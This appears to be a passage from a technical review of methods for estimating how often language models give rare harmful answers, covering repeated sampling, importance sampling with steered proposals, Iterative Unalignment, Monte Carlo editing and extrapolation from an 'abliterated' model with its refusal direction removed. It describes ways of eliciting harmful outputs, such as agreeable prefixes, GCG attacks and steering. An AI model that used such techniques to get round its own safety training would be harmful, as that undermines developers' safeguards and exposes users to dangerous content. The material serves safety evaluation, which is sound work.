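| 1,000 | 10% | 63% |

Model B looks much worse after 1,000 samples, although model A gives ten times as many harmful answers overall. Angell and colleagues found a similar reversal. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with fewer samples, but to more requests after about 1,000 samples per request.

False positives could explain part of these results, but the table limits how much. If the judge had wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless answers to every request, nearly every request would have had a flagged answer after 10,000 samples. But 82.1% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B had none, so a false-positive rate spread evenly across requests could be at most about 0.002%. For Llama-3.2-1B, where almost every request had a flagged answer, the same reasoning gives a higher limit of about 0.053%. The mistakes could still be concentrated on particular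 requests, such as those where the model's refusals discuss the subject at length.

Some answers also count as harmful or not depending on where one draws the line. For example, one answer to a request about forged identity documents warned that forgery is illegal and then outlined the general steps. The judge scored it 0.75, just enough to count as harmful. The judge flagged Olmo-3-7B's answers to only about 56 requests, so people could check that model's result by reading a few answers to each.

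None of the five models is positive-only. According to their developers, all five went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The two Llama models also went through rejection sampling, and Qwen2.5 and Olmo 3 had reinforcement learning after DPO. So the harmful answers that Angell and colleagues found remained after training that included penalties.

The results also can't show which penalties work best, because the models differ in size, data and much else. Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo-3-7B are about the same size and had the same three kinds of training, yet Qwen gave harmful answers to more than three times as many requests.

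Of the models that Scholten and colleagues tested, Vicuna-7B is closer to a positive-only model. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 2 on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, without a preference loss or reinforcement learning. But these were ordinary conversations rather than safety demonstrations, so Vicuna's harmful answers are weak evidence of how a model trained carefully on refusals would behave.

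### How quickly harmful answers appear

Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, measured how the share of requests that get at least one harmful answer grows with the number of samples. They took 100 requests from each of four safety benchmarks and sampled at temperature 1 with no cut-off. The table averages their results over the four benchmarks.

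| Model | 16 samples | 64 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21.0% | 42.8% | 88.3% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 48.3% | 77.3% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.3% | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.5% | 73.5% | 98.8% |

Hajra and colleagues emphasise that the share of requests with at least one harmful answer keeps rising with more samples. Some rise is unavoidable, because adding samples cannot remove a harmful answer already found. Even a perfectly safe model would show a rise if the judge sometimes labelled safe answers as harmful. The speed of the rise is more informative. If every request to Llama-2-7B-Chat had the same harmful mass, a share of 21% after 16 samples would grow to 61% after 64 and nearly 100% after 1,024. The actual shares are 42.8% and 88.3%, so the harmful mass must vary widely between requests.

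Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B. In this one, 98% to 100% of the requests in each benchmark had at least one harmful answer after 1,024 samples. In the test by Angell and colleagues, 63.9% did after 10,000 samples. Taking more samples should have raised the second figure, so the difference must come from the requests, the judging or other details of the set-up, and neither percentage is a fixed property of the model.

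Repeated sampling also compares well with attacks that search for a better prompt. On AdvBench, one of the four benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B gave at least one harmful answer in 16 ordinary samples for 49% of requests. The GCG attack succeeded on 48% with one answer per request, and the other four attacks succeeded on 15% to 29%.

Sampling alone draws harmful answers from some models less often. Qwen3-32B gave harmful answers to only 56% of AdvBench requests after 1,024 samples. Adding a short agreeable phrase to each request made harmful answers much more likely, and 64 samples were then enough to find one for 99% of requests. Even with the phrase, the greedy answer was harmful for only 64% of requests, so checking that answer alone would miss many of the harmful ones.

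### Searching for varied answers

When a model is sampled 1,024 times on a harmful request, most of the answers are similar refusals, so Hajra and colleagues designed a search that uses less computing time on them. To produce 64 answers, the method writes the first 64 tokens of 1,024 answers. It keeps 256 of them, chosen for high probability under the model and for internal representations that are far apart. It then adds another 64 tokens to each, keeps 64 answers in the same way, and completes them.

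Averaged over the four models and four benchmarks, the search found a harmful answer to 96% of the requests, compared with 70% for 64 ordinary samples. The search found about as many as 1,024 complete samples did, in 8% to 29% of the running time.

The search shows that a model can produce a harmful answer, but not how often it does. It is designed to keep unusual answers, so finding 10 harmful answers in 64 does not mean that the harmful mass is 16%. Judges may also be most likely to misjudge unusual answers. One of the paper's examples of a varied harmful answer is barely coherent.

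Hajra and colleagues also used the harmful answers they found as negative examples in reinforcement learning, with the model's own refusals as positive examples. Before this training, the model gave a harmful answer to 75% of requests within 64 samples. Afterwards, the share was 36% when the negative examples came from ordinary sampling and 24% when they came from the varied search. If every request had the same harmful mass, the fall from 75% to 24% would mean that this mass dropped from about 2.1% to 0.4%.

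They attribute the better result to covering a wider range of failures. The varied search usually finds a larger number of harmful answers too, so the amount of training data may also have mattered. They did not train a model on the refusals alone, which would have shown how much the negative examples added. Even the best version gave a harmful answer to about one request in four.

### How decoding settings change the result

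All these figures depend on the decoding setting, as the first section explained, and the setting can greatly affect a test's results. Suppose a model assigns probability 99.9% to beginning its answer with a refusal and 0.1% to a harmful opening, and that the opening determines whether the answer is harmful. The table shows the results a test of this model would produce.

| Decoding setting | Harmful mass | Expected harmful answers in 10,000 |
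|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p of 0.9, temperature 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.0001% | 0.01 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.005% | 0.5 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.1% | 10 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 1% | 99 |

If a service runs this model at temperature 0.7, a measurement at temperature 1 would overstate the harm by a factor of nearly 20. A test at 0.7 would probably find no harmful completions in 10,000 samples, even if users could make them more frequent by raising the temperature themselves.

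With 64 samples per request, Hajra and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to more requests as they raised either the temperature or the top-p cut-off. But when they varied the temperature in their search for diverse answers, the success rate rose up to a temperature of 1 and then fell, which they attribute to answers becoming too random.

Scholten and colleagues still found harmful answers with a top-p of 0.9, but their bounds apply only to that setting, and the same models could produce more harm without the cut-off. In their unlearning tests, they also tried lowering the temperature as a safeguard. This made the amount of leaked information vary less between answers, but it also made the model's answers to unrelated questions less varied.

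## How can importance sampling measure harm too rare to sample directly?

Importance sampling draws completions from a second model that writes harmful ones far more often than the model being tested, then corrects for the difference between the two models. With an ideal second model, a few hundred completions could replace millions of plain samples. In the main published test on language models, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, but in a later test by another group it was no more precise. The reduction depends on how evenly the second model covers the harmful completions that the tested model would write.

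### Sampling from one model to measure another

Let $p(y)$ be the probability of completion $y$ under the target model, which is the model being measured, and $q(y)$ its probability under the proposal model, which supplies the samples. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if the judge labels the completion harmful and 0 otherwise. For a fixed prompt, the harmful mass is

$$m = \sum_y p(y)\,h(y) = \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,h(y)$$

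The second sum is an average over completions drawn from the proposal model. A tester can therefore draw $n$ completions from it, judge each one and compute

$$\hat m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(y_i)\,h(y_i), \qquad w(y) = \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The ratio $w$ is the importance weight. If the proposal model generates a harmful completion 1,000 times as often as the target model does, each occurrence has a weight of 1/1,000.

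The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals $m$ on average, as long as the proposal model can produce every harmful completion that the target can. If the proposal can't produce some of them, the second sum leaves them out and the estimate is too low on average. The proposal doesn't have to produce every harmless completion, because those contribute nothing to the sum. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so another language model with the same vocabulary and no top-k or top-p cutoff meets the condition almost automatically.

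The ideal proposal is the target's own distribution restricted to harmful completions:

$$q^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,h(y)}{m}$$

Every weight then equals $m$, so a single sample gives the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because its formula contains the unknown $m$.

An imperfect proposal can still give a precise estimate. Suppose the true harmful mass is 0.0001 and the proposal model writes harmful completions half the time, in the same relative proportions as the target model. Every harmful completion then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples are harmful, so the estimate is about 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001. The estimate varies between runs only because the number of harmful completions varies, which gives a relative standard error of about 4.5%. Plain sampling would produce an average of 0.05 harmful completions in 500 samples, and would need about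 5 million samples to reach the same precision.

### What unequal weights do

Proposal models rarely preserve the proportions. The four-completion model from the first section agreed to a dangerous request with probability 0.01. Suppose a proposal model agrees half the time but otherwise continues exactly as the target would.

| Harmful completion | Target | Proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, then gives the dangerous content | 0.00600 | 0.3000 | 0.02 |
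| Refuses, then gives it anyway | 0.00099 | 0.0005 | 1.98 |

The true harmful mass is 0.00699. A typical run of 100 samples contains about 30 harmful completions that begin by agreeing and none that begin with a refusal, so its estimate is 0.0060, which is 14% too low. About one run in 20 includes a harmful completion that begins with a refusal, and the large weight on that completion raises the estimate to about 0.026, nearly four times the true value. These occasional overestimates offset the more common underestimates, so the average over all runs is correct.

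Testers often summarise the weights as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative. The usual formula, given in *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021), is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \bar w_i^2}$$

where each $\bar w_i$ is a weight divided by the sum of the weights. The result lies between 1 and the number of samples. For the harmful completions in the typical run above, it is 30. In the run with the rare completion, one weight makes up 77% of the total and the effective sample size falls to 1.7. The reassuring figure comes from the run that missed a seventh of the harm.

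Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, argue that the effective sample size formula rests on so many assumptions that it is hard to consider even a reasonable approximation. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the estimated variance is also unreliable. They prove that for any tolerance, the samples will probably pass a test based on estimated variance by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however hard the problem is. They suggest tracking the largest weight's share of the total weight instead, averaged over repeated runs, but give an example in which this also fails because the decisive sample almost never appears.

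If the weights were fully known, the error would be easy to calculate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split it into two parts:

$$\left(\text{relative error}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the proposal model's harmful mass, and $\chi^2$ is the variance of the weights among its harmful completions, divided by the square of their mean weight. The first part shrinks as $r$ increases. The second is zero when the weights are equal and can grow without limit. With $r = 0.5$, $\chi^2 = 0$ and 500 samples, the formula gives the 4.5% above.

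### Why long completions are hard

A completion's probability is a product over its tokens, so its weight is too:

$$w(y) = \prod_t \frac{p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{q(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

A ratio of 1.05 at each of 200 tokens multiplies to about 17,000. The product varies between harmful completions because they contain different tokens, and this variation, rather than the product's size, makes the estimate less reliable. The table shows the effect over 200 tokens if the logarithm of the ratio varies independently from token to token, again with 500 samples, half of them harmful.

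| Typical variation in the ratio at each token | Effective number of harmful samples, out of 250 | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 4.5% |
| 3.5% | 195 | 5.6% |
| 7% | 92 | 9.4% |
| 14% | 4.6 | 47% |
| 21% | 0.03 | about 570% |

The last row has a larger relative error than the roughly 450% expected from 500 plain samples. Most such runs would underestimate the probability of harm, and a few would greatly overestimate it. The effective sample sizes here come from the true spread of the weights. The usual formula, applied to a real sample, never gives less than 1, so a tester using it could not see how bad the last row is.

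Chatterjee and Diaconis give a general rule for the number of samples needed:

$$n \approx e^{\mathrm{KL}(q^*,\, q)}$$

The KL divergence measures how badly the proposal fits the ideal one. For plain sampling, where $q = p$, the divergence is $\ln(1/m)$ and the rule gives $1/m$ samples, or 10,000 for a harmful mass $m$ of 0.0001. If the proposal produces harmful completions half the time, and those completions have equal importance weights, the rule gives 2 samples. Estimates start to become usable at these sample sizes, and high precision takes more samples.

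The divergence adds up over tokens, so the number of samples required grows exponentially with completion length. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token completion has a divergence of 10 nats and requires about 22,000 samples, while a 400-token completion requires about 485 million.

The rule can give far too few samples when the log-weights vary widely, which Chatterjee and Diaconis's full theorem allows for. For the four-completion model, it gives only 5 or 6, because the divergence averages logarithms and the poorly covered completion accounts for only a seventh of the harm. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact condition for when the estimate converges. Applied to harmful mass, the condition is that the amount a harmful completion drawn from the target would add to the estimate, $w/n$, must almost always become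 negligible compared with $m$. In a run of 100 samples, a single refusal followed by dangerous content adds 283% of the true mass, and reducing that to 10% takes about 2,800 samples.

### Building a proposal model

Angell and colleagues make their proposal model by steering the target model, which means shifting its internal activations as it writes so that harmful answers become more common. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but they resemble the target's own harmful answers less closely, and their importance weights become more uneven.

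Two adjustments bring the proposal back towards the target. One is to mix the two models at every token, giving the target a share $\alpha$:

$$q_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha\,p$$

The mixture's probability is always at least $\alpha p$, so the proposal can generate anything the target can, and no single token's ratio can exceed $1/\alpha$. But this cap does little to limit the weight of a long completion. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the cap is 10 for one token and $10^{200}$ for 200 tokens.

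The other adjustment lets the steered model write only the first few tokens, then switches to the target for the rest. After the switch, every ratio is exactly 1. In the row of the table with 14% variation, switching after 20 tokens would raise the effective number of harmful samples from 4.6 to 168, if the target still completed the answer harmfully as often. Shallow safety alignment makes this plausible, since Qi and colleagues found that chat models often continue a harmful opening given to them. Switching helps less with harm that follows an initial refusal, because steering makes those refusals rarer.

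The strength, the mixing share and the switching point have to be chosen together. Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, which looks for the settings $\phi$ that minimise $\mathrm{KL}(q^*, q_\phi)$. This amounts to finding the proposal with the lowest cross-entropy loss on the harmful completions that the target would write. Nobody can sample those completions directly, so the researchers draw $k$ completions using randomly chosen settings, weight them as before and compute

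$$L(\phi) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(y_i)\,h(y_i)\,\ln q_\phi(y_i)$$

Here $w$ compares the target with the random mixture of settings that produced the samples. Scoring another combination of settings requires only its probabilities for the existing completions. For each target model, Angell and colleagues ran this search on a tenth of the requests, then used the best-scoring combination for every request.

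Angell and colleagues describe the search as minimising the variance of the estimate, but minimising KL divergence does not always minimise variance. Suppose the only adjustable setting in the four-completion example is how often the proposal model agrees. The cross-entropy method chooses 86%, the share of the harm that comes through agreement. The refusing route then becomes so rare in the samples that its weight rises to about 7, and the variance is the same as for plain sampling. Agreeing 20% of the time would give the lowest variance. The search still worked well in their experiments. With 500 samples, the chosen proposal had a lower error than proposals with any other steering strength they tried, for all five target models.

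### How well the estimates matched plain sampling

Angell and colleagues tested the method on the five models and 313 StrongREJECT requests from their repeated-sampling experiment. For each request, they compared an estimate from 1,000 weighted samples with a reference value from 10,000 plain ones. Most estimates were close to the reference. They report that the weighted estimates approached the reference with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling needed, and that the method could estimate harmful masses of around 0.0001 from 500 samples.

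They also tested sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, two kinds of misbehaviour that ordinary questions can elicit. For each, they used 20 leading but innocent questions, with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as the target models. A response counted only if a model judge scored it at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence, which excluded garbled text. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and it helped more with sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

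Noisy reference values limit what the StrongREJECT comparison can establish. Yang and colleagues point out that the smallest nonzero reference is 0.0001, or one harmful answer in 10,000. At that level, plain sampling has a relative error of about 100%. Matching that precision with 500 weighted samples is a modest achievement, since the error could be as low as 4.5% if the weights were equal. The estimates may have been more precise than the reference, but this comparison could not show it.

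Angell and colleagues also left out requests whose reference value was zero, which were about 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. This can make good estimates look bad. If a request's true harmful mass is 0.00001, there is about a 10% chance that 10,000 plain samples contain a harmful answer. If one appears, the reference is at least 0.0001, so it is at least ten times too high and a correct estimate looks at least ten times too low. Otherwise, the request is left out of the comparison, and any error in its estimate isn't counted.

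### Tests by another group

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) compared Angell and colleagues' estimator with their own method. In one test, the rare event was a toxic continuation from TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. For one prompt, they estimated the probability of this event at 0.00124% from about a million plain samples. The table compares repeated runs of Angell and colleagues' estimator with the results expected from plain sampling with the same number of samples (14,336).

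| | Angell and colleagues' estimator | Plain sampling, calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Share of samples that are toxic | 45% | 0.00124% |
| Average estimate | 0.00167% | 0.00124% |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0.0037% | 0.0029% |
| Runs that find nothing | 11% | 84% |

The effective sample size was 747, which would normally suggest an error of about 4%. But the spread of estimates between runs was three times the true probability, slightly larger than with plain sampling. Importance sampling was still much better at showing that the event could happen, because plain sampling would have found no cases in most runs.

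Liu and colleagues also tried it on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run.

| Type of request | Reference from 10,000 plain samples | Estimate | Share of the estimator's samples that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.34% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 1.88% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.39% |

The proposal model wrote harmful answers about as rarely as the target did, so it barely served its purpose of producing them more often. The harm was also common enough to measure by plain sampling. These results are weak evidence of how well importance sampling can work, especially since the researchers were promoting a competing method, but they do show how much it depends on finding good settings.

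Importance sampling can also underestimate harm when the definition of harm is broadened after sampling. For another story prompt, the estimator's average was about 3% above the reference. Liu and colleagues then lowered the toxicity cutoff and reused the same samples. The reference rose to 0.0289%, but the estimate reached only 0.0121%. They explain that an ideal proposal for the old definition would never generate the completions that only the new definition counts as harmful. Mixing the target model into the proposal gives those completions some chance of being sampled, but they can still be so rare that a typical run misses them. A tester who lowered the StrongREJECT cutoff from 0.75 to 0.5 would have the same problem and would need to choose the proposal again.

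### Estimates too small to check

Some of Angell and colleagues' estimates are far too small to confirm with 10,000 plain samples. For one StrongREJECT request, about making someone feel inferior, they report $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ for Llama-3.1-8B, $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$ for Phi-4 and zero for Qwen2.5-7B. The true probability for Qwen2.5-7B cannot be exactly zero, because softmax never outputs an exact zero.

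Dividing an unbiased, nonnegative estimate by 20 gives a 95% lower bound on the harmful mass. Such an estimate can exceed 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time, since otherwise its average would exceed the true value. No similar calculation gives an upper bound, which is what a developer needs to argue that a model is safe. An estimate of $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$ shows that the harmful answers the proposal model found are extremely unlikely under the target, but the target may have other, more likely harmful answers that the proposal model seldom writes. If 10,000 samples drawn directly from the target contain no harm, they support an upper bound of 0.03%, and a tiny weighted estimate does not lower it.

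Importance sampling also makes the effect of judge errors more erratic. In the earlier example with a harmful mass of 0.0001, the harmful completions have weights of 0.0002, but the harmless ones have an average weight of about 2, because the target writes them twice as often as the proposal model does. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless completion of average weight, the mistake adds 2/500, or 0.4%, to an estimate that should be 0.01%. False positives add the same amount on average as in plain sampling, but here a single one can make the estimate many times too high. Testers can easily look for such mistakes by sorting the flagged answers by weight and reading the heaviest first.

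The method also needs access that outsiders often lack. Steering requires the model's weights, and the calculation requires the target's probability for every token of every sampled answer. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposal distributions might require only supplying the start of an answer and reading the output probabilities. They tested single replies from models that do not write out their reasoning first. They propose extending the method to reasoning models by including the reasoning tokens in the importance weight, which could add thousands of ratios to the product unless sampling switches from the proposal to the target early.

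A developer with full access could also use importance sampling to compare a model before and after positive-only fine-tuning. The developer would draw one set of completions and weight it twice, once with each version's probabilities. Because the two estimates would share the same samples and judge decisions, part of the random error would cancel in the comparison. The proposal distribution would have to cover the harmful answers of both versions, though, because fine-tuning can change which harmful answers are most likely as well as how likely they are overall.

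## How rare an output can newer estimators measure, and how are they checked?

Researchers have estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion and confirmed the estimates independently, but only for single chosen tokens in short texts. For harmful or toxic answers, estimates have been checked only down to about one in 100,000, because finding the true probability of anything rarer takes too many samples. Newer methods try to improve on the steered proposal models of Angell and colleagues by training the proposal model directly, editing one completion step by step, copying promising partial answers, or extrapolating from a less safe model.

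### Training a copy of the model to produce the event

Yang and colleagues make a proposal model by training a copy of the target model to produce the rare event, a method they call Iterative Unalignment. If the event happens once in 100 million completions, early training samples will not contain it, so there is nothing to reward. They instead reward a surrogate, a smooth stand-in for the event that has a useful value for every sample. When the event is the appearance of a particular token, the surrogate is the copy's average log-probability for that token across all positions. Training can raise this average long before the token appears.

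If training pushes too hard, the copy reaches the event through a few unnatural texts, and the texts the target would actually write get very large importance weights. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the target:

$$J = \text{average over } y \text{ from } q \text{ of } \Big[S(y) - \lambda \sum_t \mathrm{KL}(q_t, p_t)\Big]$$

Here $S$ is the surrogate, and $q_t$ and $p_t$ are the copy's and the target's predictions for token $t$. The penalty strength $\lambda$ depends on the effective sample size, so it rises when the weights become too uneven and keeps the copy closer to the target. After 300 rounds of 128 completions each, training stops and the tester draws fresh samples for an ordinary importance-sampling estimate.

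Yang and colleagues tested this on 319 events, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion) with completions of 10 to 50 tokens. In 246 of them, a chosen token had to appear. The rest involved combinations of three tokens or a simple profanity classifier. The table shows how many samples GPT-2 needed for 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value, for tokens with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million.

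| Completion length | Iterative Unalignment | Plain sampling | Saving in computing time, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 349 | 87 million | 1,750 times |
| 30 tokens | 255 | 77 million | 1,660 times |
| 50 tokens | 1,103 | 92 million | 949 times |

For 50-token completions, this means 37 minutes on one GPU instead of about 25 days. The paper's headline saving of more than 800 times comes from this group of events. Across all single-token tests with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, including those on Gemma-2, the median saving was 5,670 times.

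Training the copy takes more computing time than it saves when the event is fairly common. For three tokens in a fixed order with a probability of one in 10,000, the method used more than twice as much computing time as plain sampling. For a similar event with a probability of one in 800,000, it used one thirty-fifth as much.

Events that can happen in many ways were also harder to estimate. One such event, three tokens appearing in any order, had a probability of 3.7 in a million and needed 4,096 samples, over ten times as many as it took to estimate single tokens about a hundred times rarer. Harmful answers vary far more than this, so the method would probably reduce the number of samples less for them than it did for single tokens.

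A surrogate for harm is also harder to design. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. The surrogate could reward the delete command alone, because the event cannot happen without it. That would waste some samples on agents without the permissions, but it would not exclude any failures. For a harmful request, an obvious surrogate is the probability of an agreeable opening. It would give little weight to answers that refuse and then give the dangerous content, which made up a seventh of the harm in the four-completion example.

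The profanity tests come closest to measuring harm. At the strictest cutoff, estimation took 64 samples instead of about 35,000 for GPT-2, and 384 instead of about 47,000 for Gemma-2. But these events had probabilities of 6 to 9 in 100,000, and the reference values had errors of 15% to 18%.

### Editing a completion step by step

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, avoid training a proposal model. They choose a score $\phi$ that measures how unusual a completion is, and sample from a tilted distribution that favours high scores:

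$$p_\lambda(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{\lambda \phi(y)}$$

RePULSe's target distribution has the same form, with low reward as the score. Dorman and colleagues sample from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes a long series of random changes to one completion. Each step cuts the completion at a random point, generates a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result.

In a July 2026 talk, Dorman and colleagues illustrated this with the prompt "The sky is" and a readability index that is higher for more difficult text. One change raised the score from −3.86 to 2.26, so the method accepted it automatically. The next would have lowered the score to 0.91 and had a 0.87 chance of being accepted. This matches a tilt of $\lambda = 0.1$, since $e^{-0.1 \times 1.35}$ is 0.87. Because the method accepts some changes that lower the score, each completion gets its correct share of the samples in the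 long run.

The researchers repeat the process with several values of $\lambda$, combine the samples and reweight them to recover probabilities under the original model. If the model itself generates each new ending, its probabilities cancel out of both the acceptance rule and the sample weights. A tester could then use the method without access to the model's parameters or token probabilities, as long as the model can continue a partial answer and the score can be computed from the text alone.

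Dorman and colleagues applied the method to TinyStories-8M, a smaller version of the story-writing model from the previous section, to estimate how often it produces text that is very hard to read or has an unusual log-probability. The talk reported a $10^8$-fold improvement over direct sampling. Yang and colleagues object that the reference values also came from direct sampling, which leaves the estimates for the rarest outputs unchecked.

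They then tried the method on five GPT-2 events with known probabilities, using their own surrogate as the score. They gave it 1.38 times as much compute as one Iterative Unalignment estimate.

| Token | True probability | Iterative Unalignment | Dorman and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mere" | $6.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $6.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $6.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| "atten" | $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $7.4 \times 10^{-6}$ |
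| "iminary" | $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0 |
| "sembly" | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $9.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 |
| "soDeliveryDate" | $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that isolated rare completions are hard to reach with small edits, and warn that the chains can miss an event while passing a standard test of convergence. The zeros may also be due to weak tilts, which made "mere" only 1.7 times as common as in ordinary samples, while Iterative Unalignment put it in 62% of its completions. Yang and colleagues used the same ten tilts for every event and did not try stronger ones for the rarest tokens. The method therefore failed at these settings, but the comparison doesn't establish a general limit at one in 100,000.

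### Copying promising partial answers

Sequential Monte Carlo generates many answers in parallel and compares them at intervals. It copies the partial answers that seem most likely to end in the rare event, drops some of the others, and adjusts the answers' weights to keep the estimate correct on average.

Suppose the model from the four-completion example is writing 1,000 answers, and 10 have begun by agreeing. The method could continue with 500 copies of those 10, each with a weight of 0.02, and 500 of the refusals, each with a weight of 1.98. About 300 of the agreeing copies then give the dangerous content. They add 300 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.006 to the estimate, which is the correct contribution from answers that begin by agreeing.

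But all 500 copies come from only 10 answers. Another run might begin with 7 or 13, so this part of the estimate has a relative error of at least about 32%, no matter how many copies the method makes. If the model agreed only once in a million times, a run would usually begin with no such answers to copy.

The function that guides the copying is called a twist. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) introduced learned twists for language models. Earlier versions of sequential Monte Carlo for these models used information about each token or the next few tokens, whereas a twist predicts how the whole answer will turn out. The ideal twist is the probability that a partial answer will end in the event. Calculating it exactly would require summing over every possible continuation, and Yang and colleagues count about $10^{47}$ continuations for ten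 GPT-2 tokens.

*Foresight* (2026), a paper on rare events in simulated random processes, notes that any positive twist leaves the estimate unbiased. A poor twist can still make the estimate very imprecise. Learning a good twist requires examples of the rare event, which are hard to find.

Multilevel methods approach the event in stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives the basic formula for a score $s$ and rising thresholds $L_1, \dots, L_K$, with $L_0$ low enough to include everything:

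$$\Pr(s \ge L_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

A one-in-a-million event can be split into six stages, each with a 10% chance of being reached from the one before. With 1,000 independent samples per stage, the relative error would be about 23%, and plain sampling would need over 18 million samples to match it. In practice, samples within a stage are often copies of one another, so the saving is smaller. Eshra and colleagues use the same idea to search for unusual prompts.

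*Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (Liu and colleagues, August 2026) combines twists with stages, approaching the target through increasingly rare intermediate events. Any staged method needs a score that rises gradually towards the event. The StrongREJECT judge has only five possible scores, and a plain refusal should receive the lowest. Any higher score could therefore be almost as rare as a harmful completion.

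Ordinary twisted sequential Monte Carlo, without the stages, has performed poorly. In Liu and colleagues' toxic-story test, its average estimate was only about 10% above the reference, but its estimates varied between runs about 1.5 times as much as those from plain sampling. On a request to Llama-3.1-8B about illegal goods, it found no harmful answers, although 0.25% of plain samples were harmful.

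Yang and colleagues tested a version that looked two tokens ahead instead of learning a twist. Across ten token events, it was slightly less efficient than plain sampling because it kept copying a few high-scoring openings. Both groups were promoting other methods, and their results do not cover the multilevel version.

Liu and colleagues' alternative, the weighted ensemble, samples only from the original model. It sorts partial answers into groups and gives each group about the same number of continuations, so it samples rare kinds of answer more often than ordinary sampling would. It groups them by the model's internal state early in an answer, because the first few words often contain nothing that a judge would flag, and by the judge's score later on.

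With the best settings, the weighted ensemble needed about half as many samples as plain sampling in the toxic-story test, but it needed more than twice as many when it used the judge's score throughout. When the researchers lowered the toxicity cutoff after sampling, the ensemble's estimate from the existing samples was within 2% of the new reference, while Angell and colleagues' estimator gave less than half the reference value.

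### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri avoid weights altogether. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, measures harm in less safe models, where it is common, and uses the trend to predict how rare it is in the target. They used Qwen3 4B and an "abliterated" version of it, from which someone had removed the internal direction linked to refusing. At each token, they mixed the logits of the two:

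$$z(\alpha) = \alpha\, z_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{abliterated}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the abliterated model, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the original. The method finds a value of $\alpha$ at which about half the answers comply with the harmful request, then raises $\alpha$ towards 1 in steps of 0.05, sampling up to 100 answers at each step. It stops when none comply, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, and extends the line to $\alpha = 1$. If 10% of answers complied at $\alpha = 0.4$ and 1% at $\alpha = 0.6$, the prediction for the original model would be 0.01%.

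The method assumes that the line stays straight outside the measured range. There is good reason to expect this for a single choice between refusing and complying, because the log-odds of complying equal the gap between the two logits, which changes linearly with $\alpha$. When the compliance rate is small, its logarithm is also nearly linear in $\alpha$.

The line can bend when a model has several ways to comply. Suppose one kind of harmful answer has a rate of 10% at $\alpha = 0.4$ and becomes ten times rarer with each 0.1 increase in $\alpha$. A second kind has a rate of 0.1% at the same setting but becomes ten times rarer only with each 0.3 increase. A hundred samples per setting would mostly show the first kind, and extending the line fitted to them would give a rate of roughly one in 10 million for the original model. The true rate would be one in 100,000, almost all of it from the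 second kind. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical finding and may not hold elsewhere.

The test used HarmBench requests for which the model had never complied in 100 answers. The task was to predict which of these would draw at least one compliant answer in 100,000. The method sorted the requests as accurately as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers. It also beat importance sampling, although that baseline used the abliterated model as an untuned proposal.

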